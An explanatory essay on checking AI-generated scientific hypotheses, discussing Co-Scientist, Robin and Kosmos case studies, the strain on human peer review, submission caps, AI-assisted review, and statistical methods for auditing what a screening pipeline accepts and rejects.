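Testing a new biological hypothesis can take years. Scientists at Imperial College London avoided the wait by giving Co-Scientist a question they had already answered in the laboratory, in work they had not yet published, according to the university's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. First Proof's mathematicians choose their test problems in the same way.

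The researchers wanted to know how cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance between bacteria, had spread to so many bacterial species. A cf-PICI travels in a protein shell with a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. The researchers' experiments had shown that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that a new tail lets a cf-PICI enter new species. Co-Scientist ran for two days and ranked this explanation first.

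The dispute is over how much of the answer the researchers had already given the system. They gave it their 2023 paper on how these elements take tails from phages. When they published that paper, they thought an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system could have reached the right answer without unusual insight if it had overlooked the supposed restriction in the 2023 paper. José Penadés, one of the researchers, has acknowledged that everything the system needed was already in print, though scattered across different publications.

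In a forum discussion, *sparks of original thought*, one commenter argues that the system merely combined what it had been given. Another points to a different hypothesis on its list, which Penadés said his team had never considered and was now investigating. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team's own account, also reports that some of the five highest-ranked hypotheses led to new research. These hypotheses are more interesting for judging originality, but there is no known answer to compare them with.

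The match is good evidence that Co-Scientist can find and combine relevant facts. This ability is useful, since the scientists had the same 2023 paper but their belief in the restriction may have held them back. The match is much weaker evidence that the system can discover something the literature does not already suggest. Running the system repeatedly with and without the 2023 paper would help distinguish these abilities. A builder could run the same kind of test on a laboratory's unpublished results if someone records everything the generator received or could find online.

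### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin handles more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist. It searches the literature and proposes drugs, people carry out the experiments, and Robin then analyses the results and proposes more drugs. In *Robin*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

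1. The system reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease and ranked them.
2. It settled on *phagocytosis*, the process by which cells at the back of the eye swallow the debris that light-sensing cells shed. This process works poorly in patients.
3. It reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 drugs that might strengthen phagocytosis, which an AI judge then ranked.
4. The researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, strengthened phagocytosis by blocking an enzyme called ROCK.
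5. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

The first round tested Robin's ranking more directly than the leukaemia experiments tested Co-Scientist's, because the researchers took the top five drugs instead of asking experts to choose among 30. But the number of drugs tested is unclear. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first round included ten drugs, not five. The preprint's list of compounds has 21 entries, two of which the researchers used together, and this fits two rounds of ten better than a round of five and a round of ten. The hit rate across both rounds should therefore be calculated out of either 15 or 20 drugs, depending on which count is correct.

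The size of ripasudil's effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis agent calculated that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human analyst got 1.75-fold from the same data. Clinical Laboratory International quotes 1.89-fold from the published paper.

The data came from an instrument that measures how brightly individual cells glow after swallowing fluorescent beads. An analyst first has to decide which signals come from single, living cells, and different choices give different answers. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues say there was very little of it, so this step doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two results. Both analyses found that ripasudil worked, which is enough to justify another experiment. But the first number would have badly misled a reader trying to judge whether the effect is large enough to help a patient.

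Robin can also run ten analyses of the same data and combine them, though this wouldn't correct a mistake that all ten share.

The cell test differed from the disease in several ways. The researchers used a standard laboratory cell line, and they used beads, which were easier to get than the natural debris Robin had recommended. They also tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so its better result may partly reflect the dose. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure. According to Rodriques and colleagues, the *Nature* paper includes tests on cells taken from human eyes, which more closely match a patient's.

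Getting the drug to the right place is a separate problem. Ripasudil's established uses are at the front of the eye. *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases*, a review of treatments for retinal scarring, notes that it remains difficult to deliver small-molecule drugs to the back of the eye effectively and with lasting results. Experiments on cells in a dish cannot reveal this obstacle because the drug is applied directly to the cells.

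Researchers also disagree about how original the idea was. Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 strengthened phagocytosis in cells from human donors, so the first laboratory success partly repeated a known result. The new claim was that ROCK inhibitors might treat dry macular degeneration by strengthening phagocytosis. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people called the idea obvious in retrospect, and that FutureHouse agreed it was not a bold creative leap. In a commentary on both *Nature* papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote that the successful hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin largely recombine known facts.

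A hypothesis that joins two established findings is more likely to be true than one that needs entirely new biology, and if it involves an approved drug, the drug comes with a safety record. However, somebody else may already have had the same idea, so a thorough literature search is more important.

### Grading Kosmos's reports

Kosmos, which some of Robin's developers released in November 2025, works mainly on the first two levels of the ladder. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours, writing an average of 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. It summarises its findings in three or four reports, where every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis.

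Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of Kosmos by asking expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They found 79.4% of the statements to be supported.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
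|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The rate is lowest for interpretations, which are usually the reason people read a scientific report. This rate is also the least certain because it is based on only 19 statements. The true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%, and a different choice of reports might widen that range.

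One of Kosmos's successful runs shows why interpretation is harder. Kosmos analyzed data from mice whose brains had been protected from injury by cooling. It found that cooling mainly changed the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its results almost exactly matched the scientists' unpublished analysis. It then concluded that the brain was recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the dataset included only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was producing it.

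A conclusion that depends on several statements is less reliable than any one of them. If each statement has a 79.4% chance of being accurate and the errors are independent, three statements are all accurate 50% of the time, five 32% and ten 10%.

A more realistic argument might use two results from data analysis, one fact from the literature and one interpretation that ties them together. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

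0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.35

Errors in one report are unlikely to be fully independent. The chance that all the statements are correct rises to 58%, the rate for the interpretation alone, if the errors overlap as much as possible, and falls to 11% if they overlap as little as possible. Some conclusions would still hold if one statement were wrong, because other evidence supports them. A reviewer should therefore first check the statements that a conclusion can't do without.

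The grades measure whether statements agree with the data and the literature, not whether they are true of living things. If a dataset is misleading, an expert who repeats the analysis will get the same misleading result and mark the statement as supported.

### An independent audit

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three whole hypotheses from Kosmos about radiation biology, rather than single statements. They compared each hypothesis with a *null model*, which shows what would happen by chance. In most cases, they replaced the genes Kosmos had named with thousands of random selections from the same dataset and counted how often the random genes did as well.

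| Hypothesis | Random choices that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the gene p53 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes in breast cancer cells | 34.1% | Not supported |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 0.39% | Supported |
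| Activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 1.7% on one measure, 37% on another | Ambiguous |

The auditors count OGT and CDO1 as one hypothesis with a mixed result, so they describe the outcome as one success, one failure and one uncertain case. Three hypotheses are too few to establish an error rate for Kosmos, but the audit does show the value of a simple comparison with random genes. The p53 claim came with a sensible biological explanation, yet three quarters of random gene sets had a relationship at least as strong.

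However, "refuted" is too strong a word for that result, because the dataset had only four usable cell lines. Four items fall into a perfect order, forwards or backwards, in 2 of 24 possible arrangements, or 8% of the time by chance. An ordinary rank test on four lines therefore can't reach the 5% threshold even if the hypothesis is right. The observed relationship was weak and ran in the wrong direction, so it doesn't support the claim, but rejecting the claim would require a larger dataset.

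The CDO1 result, by contrast, may look stronger than it is. Nusrat and Nusrat found a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. But Kosmos may have picked CDO1 after searching many genes in the same data, and the comparison with random genes doesn't correct for such a search. If the dataset contains 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would do at least as well, and a search would probably find one.

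The prostate cancer signature scored 0.613 on the *concordance index*, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first. Guessing would score 0.5, and only 1.7% of random signatures matched the signature's score. However, 37% of random signatures did as well on the size of the difference in risk. This difference depends partly on how widely the scores are spread, so the concordance index may be the fairer comparison. The auditors suspect that the signature mostly reflects how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many groups of genes can indicate. If so, the prediction could be real without being a new discovery.

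Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed, and that random genes are an imperfect comparison because the activity of related genes tends to rise and fall together. A better test of CDO1 would use new breast cancer cell lines, with the gene and the expected direction of the effect fixed beforehand. Researchers would have to change the gene's activity in living cells and irradiate them to find out whether CDO1 influences the response to radiation or is only correlated with it.

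## Rationing the time of human reviewers

Experts had to check Kosmos's statements one at a time, and mathematicians had to read every proof that Aletheia's verifier accepted. Few people can do this work, and journals, conferences and preprint servers already need more of their time than they can give.

### How fast submissions are growing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference. After removing those that broke its rules, it had about 23,000 to review, nearly twice as many as the year before. It almost tripled its programme committee, to more than 28,000 people. This reduced the number of papers per member, but the new committee probably includes many inexperienced reviewers.

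*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that each of these papers received at least two human reviews. If a careful review takes eight hours, those reviews took nearly 370,000 hours, equivalent to 230 people reviewing full time for a year.

The preprint server arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to screen papers before it posts them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions more than doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

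Submissions have grown unevenly across journals. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) reports a 19% rise in the journal's submissions between 2025 and 2026. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, says that submissions to the volunteer-run *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tripled in the year to June 2026, and that single-author papers rose thirteenfold. It adds that TMLR now rejects about 53% of submissions without sending them to reviewers, up from 6% in 2023.

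### AI-written text and AI-generated findings

None of these counts measures how many papers report something that an AI system discovered. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a sudden rise in certain style words that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. That figure includes papers on human discoveries whose authors only wanted better English. In the minimum spanning tree paper, by contrast, the main ideas came from AI and the human authors worked on making them clear.

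Detecting AI-written text is weak evidence of where a finding came from, and weaker evidence of whether it is true. The detectors are also sensitive to their settings. Of 971 position papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, one detector flagged 273 as entirely AI-written. When the organisers changed the length of the passages it analysed, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026) calls it bad practice to reject a paper on a detector's result alone.

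AI-written text makes reviewing harder because reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy prose to spot careless work. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better while the underlying argument falls short.

Fabricated references are a more specific warning, because they show that nobody checked part of the paper. In May 2026, Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one reference to a paper that doesn't exist in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold rise since 2023. The twelvefold rise in most headlines counts fabricated references rather than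 affected papers.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, 91% of which had only one or two. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. The audit can't establish what caused the fabrications. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that the sharp rise in 2024 is consistent with language models having become popular earlier, given the delay before papers are published, but that companies selling fraudulent papers may also have contributed.

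A fabricated reference doesn't prove that a finding is false, or even that the author was careless. 林 (2026) interviewed the lead researcher, Maxim Topaz, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz began the project after a chatbot inserted a fake reference into a commentary. He had checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor caught it.

### Waiting for a reviewer

In the running example, 585 of the 10,000 candidates pass stage one. At eight hours each, reviewing them would take 4,680 hours, or nearly three years for one person working full time. About 106 candidates pass both stages, and reviewing only those would take about 850 hours, or roughly half a year. Stage two costs $58,500 and saves about 3,800 hours of expert time, or about $15 per hour saved. Few experts cost that little, so stage two is worth running unless the nine true claims it rejects are very valuable.

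These totals understate the delay, because candidates don't arrive at a steady pace. Suppose papers reach one reviewer at random times, and review times vary widely around an average of one day. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as *u* / (1 − *u*) days, where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on these papers.

| Share of time filled | Average wait in working days |
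|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The wait for a review grows as reviewers get busier, because only spare time can clear a backlog. A reviewer who is busy 99% of the time has one free hour in every hundred, so an unexpected eight-hour paper takes about 800 working hours to clear. If every review took exactly a day, the waits would be half as long but would climb just as steeply. A large pool of interchangeable reviewers could work closer to capacity without long waits, but only a handful of people may be able to judge a particular proof.

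Waits grow steeply as a reviewer nears full capacity, so a small reduction in load can shorten them a lot. If a reviewer is busy 95% of the time, removing one paper in ten before review cuts the average wait from 19 days to about six.

When papers arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the wait keeps growing. If a journal receives 120 papers a month and can review 100, its backlog grows by 20 a month, and after a year a new paper waits more than two months. Some journals now avoid this by rejecting papers unread. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a rejection letter that gave a lack of reviewing capacity as the only reason. This keeps the queue short, but it rejects good papers along with bad ones.

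### When almost everything looks the same

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on the mix of candidates they see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target stop looking sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

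Experts make the same mistake. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when half of the cases in a session were cancers.

A pipeline can create this problem in either direction. After stage one of the running example, only 15% of candidates are true, and a reviewer who has just rejected six in a row may dismiss the seventh too quickly. After several good stages, flawed candidates become rare and are easier to miss. If 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed and reviewers miss flaws at the rates in the tool experiment, 16 flawed papers get through. If a better filter cuts the number of flawed papers to ten, reviewers miss three. The filter is still worth having, but it reduces the number of flawed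 papers that reach reviewers by 90% and the number that get past them by only about 80%.

Those rates are only an illustration, because searching a picture takes seconds and involves no argument, whereas a mathematician can check a proof line by line and a false step has a definite location. The tendency to stop early probably carries over, since reviewers also decide when they have read enough. They may even be at a disadvantage compared with the volunteers, because journals rarely tell them whether their verdict was right. Wolfe and colleagues reduced the misses in a later study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), by giving people short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. An editor could give reviewers similar practice with a few papers whose flaws are known.

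A machine's advice introduces another error, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. This result seems more likely to apply to papers, because an AI review is also a ready-made opinion from a usually competent source. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they read the machine's.

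### Google DeepMind's account of the bottleneck

The developers of these systems also expect checking to fall behind the generation of ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce while tests remain slow and costly, and that the gap is widening in most fields.

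Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which "AI generates breakthroughs faster than humans can review them". Two eight-hour reviews of each of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would take about 11,600 hours, or seven years of one person's work, and many of the proofs surely need longer. Luong proposes making automated verification standard, combining the certainty of Lean with systems that can follow an argument in ordinary language.

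Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, says that one hallucinated claim on page ten can invalidate a whole report. Catching it may require deep expertise, so a reviewer can spend more time on a long, mostly correct output than on a short, wrong one.

The account includes no measurements of the backlog, and Google DeepMind would benefit if governments paid for more testing of what its systems propose. But the account's general argument is consistent with submission figures from institutions that gain nothing from receiving so many submissions.

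### Limiting submissions

Caps on submissions are the simplest remedy, and three recent ones differ considerably in how they treat joint work. arXiv's cap also counts rejected papers, according to theHigherGeometer's list of its terms.

| Venue | Limit per person | How joint papers count |
|---|---|---|
| *American Journal of Political Science* | Three in any 12 months, plus one by waiver | In full, for every author |
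| arXiv | Two a month, with at most three active at once | Only for the person who submits |
| TMLR | Two a year for solo papers, up to nine a year for papers with nine authors | Less for each author as the number of authors rises |

If TMLR divided each paper equally among its authors' allowances, it would have allowed 18 nine-author papers a year. The journal chose a stricter scale so that nobody could gain much by adding names. It also doubles the allowance for active reviewers, so people who review others' work can have more of their own reviewed. The arXiv rule is easier to avoid. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Boboris calls the rule a stopgap.

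The editors of the American Journal of Political Science argue that the cap is very unlikely to keep out suitable work, because they know of nobody who recently published more than three articles there in a year. That doesn't follow. Suppose the journal accepts one submission in ten and authors can't predict which. Someone who submits six papers a year would publish one every 20 months on average, but only one every 40 months under the cap. The cap is harmless only if authors can tell which of their papers are best, which the editors hope they will learn to do.

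The way a venue enforces its cap also affects how many papers it rejects. Several AI conferences in 2025 rejected an author's excess papers in order of their ID numbers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) used 11 years of data from another conference, ICLR, to show that choosing which papers to reject more carefully could avoid up to 19% of such rejections. If two coauthors are each one paper over the limit, rejecting a paper they wrote together brings both within it, while rejecting a separate paper from each loses two. Choosing papers this way reduces the number rejected but still doesn't take their quality into account.

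### Questioning authors about their work

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Of the seven who came, one answered every question. Three understood the general idea but struggled with technical details, and three couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

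The ten papers had already raised concerns, so these results don't show how common such authors are. The most useful case for a pipeline is the author who answered every question, because Shah still found a major error in one of that paper's main claims. An author can therefore know a paper well and still be wrong. This author was at least able to acknowledge the error, and TMLR allowed a corrected version.

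Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight of the papers, or about three hours each, which is too slow for thousands of submissions. TMLR will therefore use an automated interview called greCAPTCHA for some papers from January 2027, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). In a test, 31 researchers answered questions about one of their own papers and an unfamiliar one. The system separated the two sets of answers fairly well, but its lowest reported error rate was about 20%.

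Suppose that 90 of 100 interviewed authors understand their papers and that the system misjudges 20% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. It fails 18 of the 90 and eight of the other ten, so about 70% of the people who fail understand their papers. Participants also worried that the test penalises slow typists and people who write in a second language, and that it includes questions about parts of a paper that a co-author wrote. A failed interview should lead to a conversation with an editor rather than a rejection.

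Even a perfect interview would test the author's understanding rather than the claim. An author who submits a true result found by an AI system but doesn't understand it should fail. That may be the right policy for a journal that needs somebody to take responsibility for the result, but a verification pipeline with the same policy would lose a true claim.

### Machine checks before human review

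A journal could instead require evidence that a computer can check. In mathematics that means a Lean proof, which lets reviewers skip checking the proof and concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one. If that takes an hour instead of eight, the 106 candidates in the running example need about 106 hours instead of 850. The extra work falls mainly on authors in areas that Lean's library doesn't cover well, as the 1.2 million lines behind an 18-page proof suggest. A journal could offer these authors a slower review by humans.

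Runnable code is a weaker requirement. An editor can rerun the code to confirm that it produces the published numbers, but the analysis may still be wrong. Sargsyan's faulty statistical test would have given the same false discoveries every time. Authors also have to prepare their files, and those who use confidential patient data may be unable to share those files.

Checking references takes less effort than either, and Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers do it automatically before peer review. However, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. The audit covered 97.1 million references, so a system that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications the audit reported. The researchers used several filters to avoid this, and 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated. The number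 of fabrications they missed is unknown because, according to Practical Neurology, the validation didn't estimate it.

At 91% precision, about one flagged reference in eleven is real. An honest author can answer a request to fix the reference in a few minutes, but an automatic penalty could do far more harm. Since May 2026, arXiv's computer science section has threatened a one-year ban for every author of a paper with clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. A person should look at the evidence before anyone imposes such a ban.

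### AI-assisted review

AAAI also tried AI reviewers, using a system built on GPT-5 that wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) left all decisions to people. In a later survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggested improvements, though they thought the AI gave too much attention to minor issues. About one in seven committee members said that an AI review had changed their evaluation, and about half thought the reviews found problems that people would have missed.

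The survey measures what people thought of the reviews, not whether the reviews were right. The pilot mostly added an extra opinion and didn't save much human time, because each paper still had at least two human reviewers.

Replacing a reviewer with an AI would save more time but carry a larger risk. Verma gave six OpenAI models 137 papers from a 2017 conference, along with the conference's instructions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds, whereas the conference had accepted under a quarter. Nobody told the models how selective to be, and newer models may be stricter, but other studies of AI judges also found them lenient. TMLR takes a sensible middle course by having its AI reviews assess only whether the evidence supports the claims, without recommending acceptance or rejection.

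AI review makes honest authors spend time answering trivial or mistaken criticisms. *AI-assisted peer review*, a literature survey, notes that a language model may also cite papers that don't exist, though the survey found few estimates of how often this happens in reviews. An author can't easily prove that a missing paper was never written, so the venue should check an AI reviewer's references before sending the review out.

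### Paying reviewers and building laboratories

Paying reviewers helps, but less than one might expect. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Offering $100 for a report within four weeks made referees faster, but shortening the deadline from six weeks to four also sped them up and cost nothing. In a later trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, offering $250 raised the share of people who agreed to review from 48% to 53%.

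Paying reviewers the full value of their work would cost much more. At $100 an hour, two eight-hour reviews come to $1,600 per paper, or about $37 million for a conference the size of AAAI. Charging authors would deter mass submission, but also honest researchers without grants. Refunding the fee for papers that reviewers find sound would help those researchers if they can afford to pay it first. Paying more also wouldn't quickly increase the number of specialists in a narrow field.

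For claims about molecules or diseases, experiments are often in shorter supply than reviewers. Google DeepMind recommends renting out time in public laboratories and investing in automated ones, and notes that the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of such facilities. More capacity would do honest scientists little harm, unless the money comes out of their grants or AI-generated proposals take their places in the queue. But automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and don't make cells grow faster.

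Faster experiments also produce more results for people to interpret. The A-Lab's robots ran the experiments behind its 41 claimed compounds in 17 days, but the argument over what the robots had made lasted more than two years.

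## Measuring what the pipeline lets through and what it throws away

If people and laboratories can fully check only a few candidate hypotheses, the builder needs to know how often the pipeline picks the right ones. Combining the stages' error rates gives the wrong answer when the stages tend to make the same mistakes, so the builder has to test the pipeline as a whole.

### Seeding the pipeline with known cases

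The most direct test is to add true and false hypotheses whose answers the builder knows but nobody has published, and count how many of each pass. The added hypotheses should enter at the first stage, unmarked and worded like the generator's own output.

In the running example, the two stages together accept 81% of true candidates and 0.25% of false ones. If the builder adds 100 true seeds and 81 pass, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 72% to 88%. The false positive rate takes many more seeds to measure because it is small. If five of 2,000 false seeds pass, the interval runs from 0.08% to 0.58%. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 81%, precision could then be from 58% to 91%.

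Measuring precision takes fewer tests because only the accepted candidates need following up. If decisive experiments show that 81 of the 106 accepted candidates are true, precision is probably between 67% and 84%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures precision this way for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers checked by hand all 316 mistakes that the system reported in 60 papers. Separately, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers to measure what share the system would catch.

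Seeds are useful only while their answers stay secret. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten mathematics questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues barred contributors from discussing their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data. They also had an independent expert check each human solution, since an error in the answer key would lower a good verifier's measured accuracy.

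Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI auditor on reports and datasets that were supposed to be free of errors. Some of the auditor's apparent false alarms were real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while preparing the material. Someone should therefore read every flag on a supposedly clean case before counting it as a false alarm.

### Why seeded cases may be too easy

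People who plant errors tend to choose obvious ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers, but AI models caught the first set so easily that it was useless as a test. Litvak then made a harder set of 100, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

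A test that uses planted errors can also miss the part of a system that fails. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks scientific manuscripts. The program found 67 of 68 planted errors, but when it was run on real papers, an AI judge rated 14% of a sample of its findings as true and 60% as false. The planted errors were broken citations and cross-references, which a simple text search can find. Most of the findings on real papers came from looking up references in databases, a step the planted errors did not test.

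The seeds should therefore include every kind of error that the pipeline is meant to stop. One of Dong's checks compared the numbers in a report with their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their sources, and would have looked perfect if those had been the only seeds. But it flagged none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the run log all contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

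Plausible errors are especially hard to catch. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) put seven kinds of error into a simulated materials database. A combination of checks caught 81% of the errors, including every error of unit or scale, but most of the errors they missed were believable values. Language models are good at producing believable errors, so a generator's own refuted candidates make more realistic test errors than mistakes that people invent. But candidates that failed only at the last stage would be too hard, because they had already passed the earlier stages. A random sample of false candidates from the start of the pipeline avoids both problems.

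A builder who plants errors can grade them by difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three of the strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. *FLAWS* (2025) instead filters out planted errors that are too easy. For most parts of a paper, fewer than a tenth of the valid errors written by GPT-5 survived the filtering. Filtering makes the test harder, but the detection rate then depends on the filter as well as the verifier.

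### Auditing the rejected candidates

Seeds estimate how often the pipeline rejects true claims in general, but not how many it rejected in a particular batch. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that even checking every accepted candidate can't reveal that number. Two batches could have identical accepted candidates even if all the rejected candidates were false in one and true in the other. Someone who examined only the accepted candidates would get the same results for both.

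An auditor therefore has to test a random sample of the rejects. The pipeline in the running example rejects 9,894 of its 10,000 candidates. Suppose the auditor tests 300 of these rejects and finds no true claims. If a share *p* of the rejects were true, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is about 1%, or about 99 missed claims. The pipeline found 81 true claims, so the auditor can't rule out that it missed more than it found.

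The pipeline missed 19 true claims, and a random sample of 300 rejects would contain none of them about 56% of the time. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples can falsely suggest that a search missed nothing. Halving the upper limit to 0.5% requires testing 598 rejects and finding no true claims among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a more sophisticated audit can't do much better, even if it uses each result to choose the next reject to test.

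The audit also needs a more accurate test than the pipeline's own. If the auditor used stage two to judge the 300 rejects, about 15 false hypotheses would pass, while the sample would contain only 0.6 true ones on average. Testing each reject with a decisive $1,000 experiment would cost $300,000, more than four times the cost of the two stages.

### Sampling near the threshold

An auditor can find more of the missed claims by focusing on candidates that almost passed. In the running example, 479 candidates passed stage one but failed stage two, including nine of the 19 missed claims.

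| Rejects that the auditor samples | Missed true claims among them | Expected number found in 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,894 | 19 | 0.6 |
| The 479 rejected at stage two | 9 | 5.6 |
| The 9,415 rejected at stage one | 10 | 0.3 |

The same approach works within a stage if true claims become rarer as the score gets worse. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review of drug discovery, describes a docking study of a dopamine receptor in which the hit rate fell almost steadily as the score worsened.

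The auditor has to estimate the number of missed claims separately for each group and then add the estimates. If the auditor tests 240 of the 479 near misses and finds five true claims, the group probably contains about ten. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes a document-search method that similarly samples batches and combines the estimates.

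The audit should also include a random sample of lower-scoring rejects. A verifier that misinterprets an unusual idea may score it very low, so sampling only near the threshold could miss the most original claims.

### Comparing the pipeline with a simpler one

Evaluators should compare an elaborate pipeline with simpler methods given the same resources, because a high hit rate alone doesn't show that the pipeline is worth the resources it uses. Simpler methods include choosing candidates at random, asking an expert to choose, or taking the generator's own top-ranked candidates.

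Expensive screening is easiest to justify when the final test is also expensive. In the running example, the two stages cost $68,500, and testing every accepted candidate in a $1,000 experiment brings the total to $174,500 for 81 true claims. The same money would pay for 174 experiments without screening, which would find about two true claims if the candidates were chosen at random. Another selection method would need a hit rate of about 46% to match the pipeline. If each experiment cost only $100, the required hit rate would drop to 10%, which an expert or the generator's own ranking might achieve.

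The expert's time should count towards the budget. In the dopamine receptor study, having people inspect the molecules led to more potent choices but did not improve the hit rate. An expert arm can therefore look better or worse depending on whether the comparison counts hits or measures their quality.

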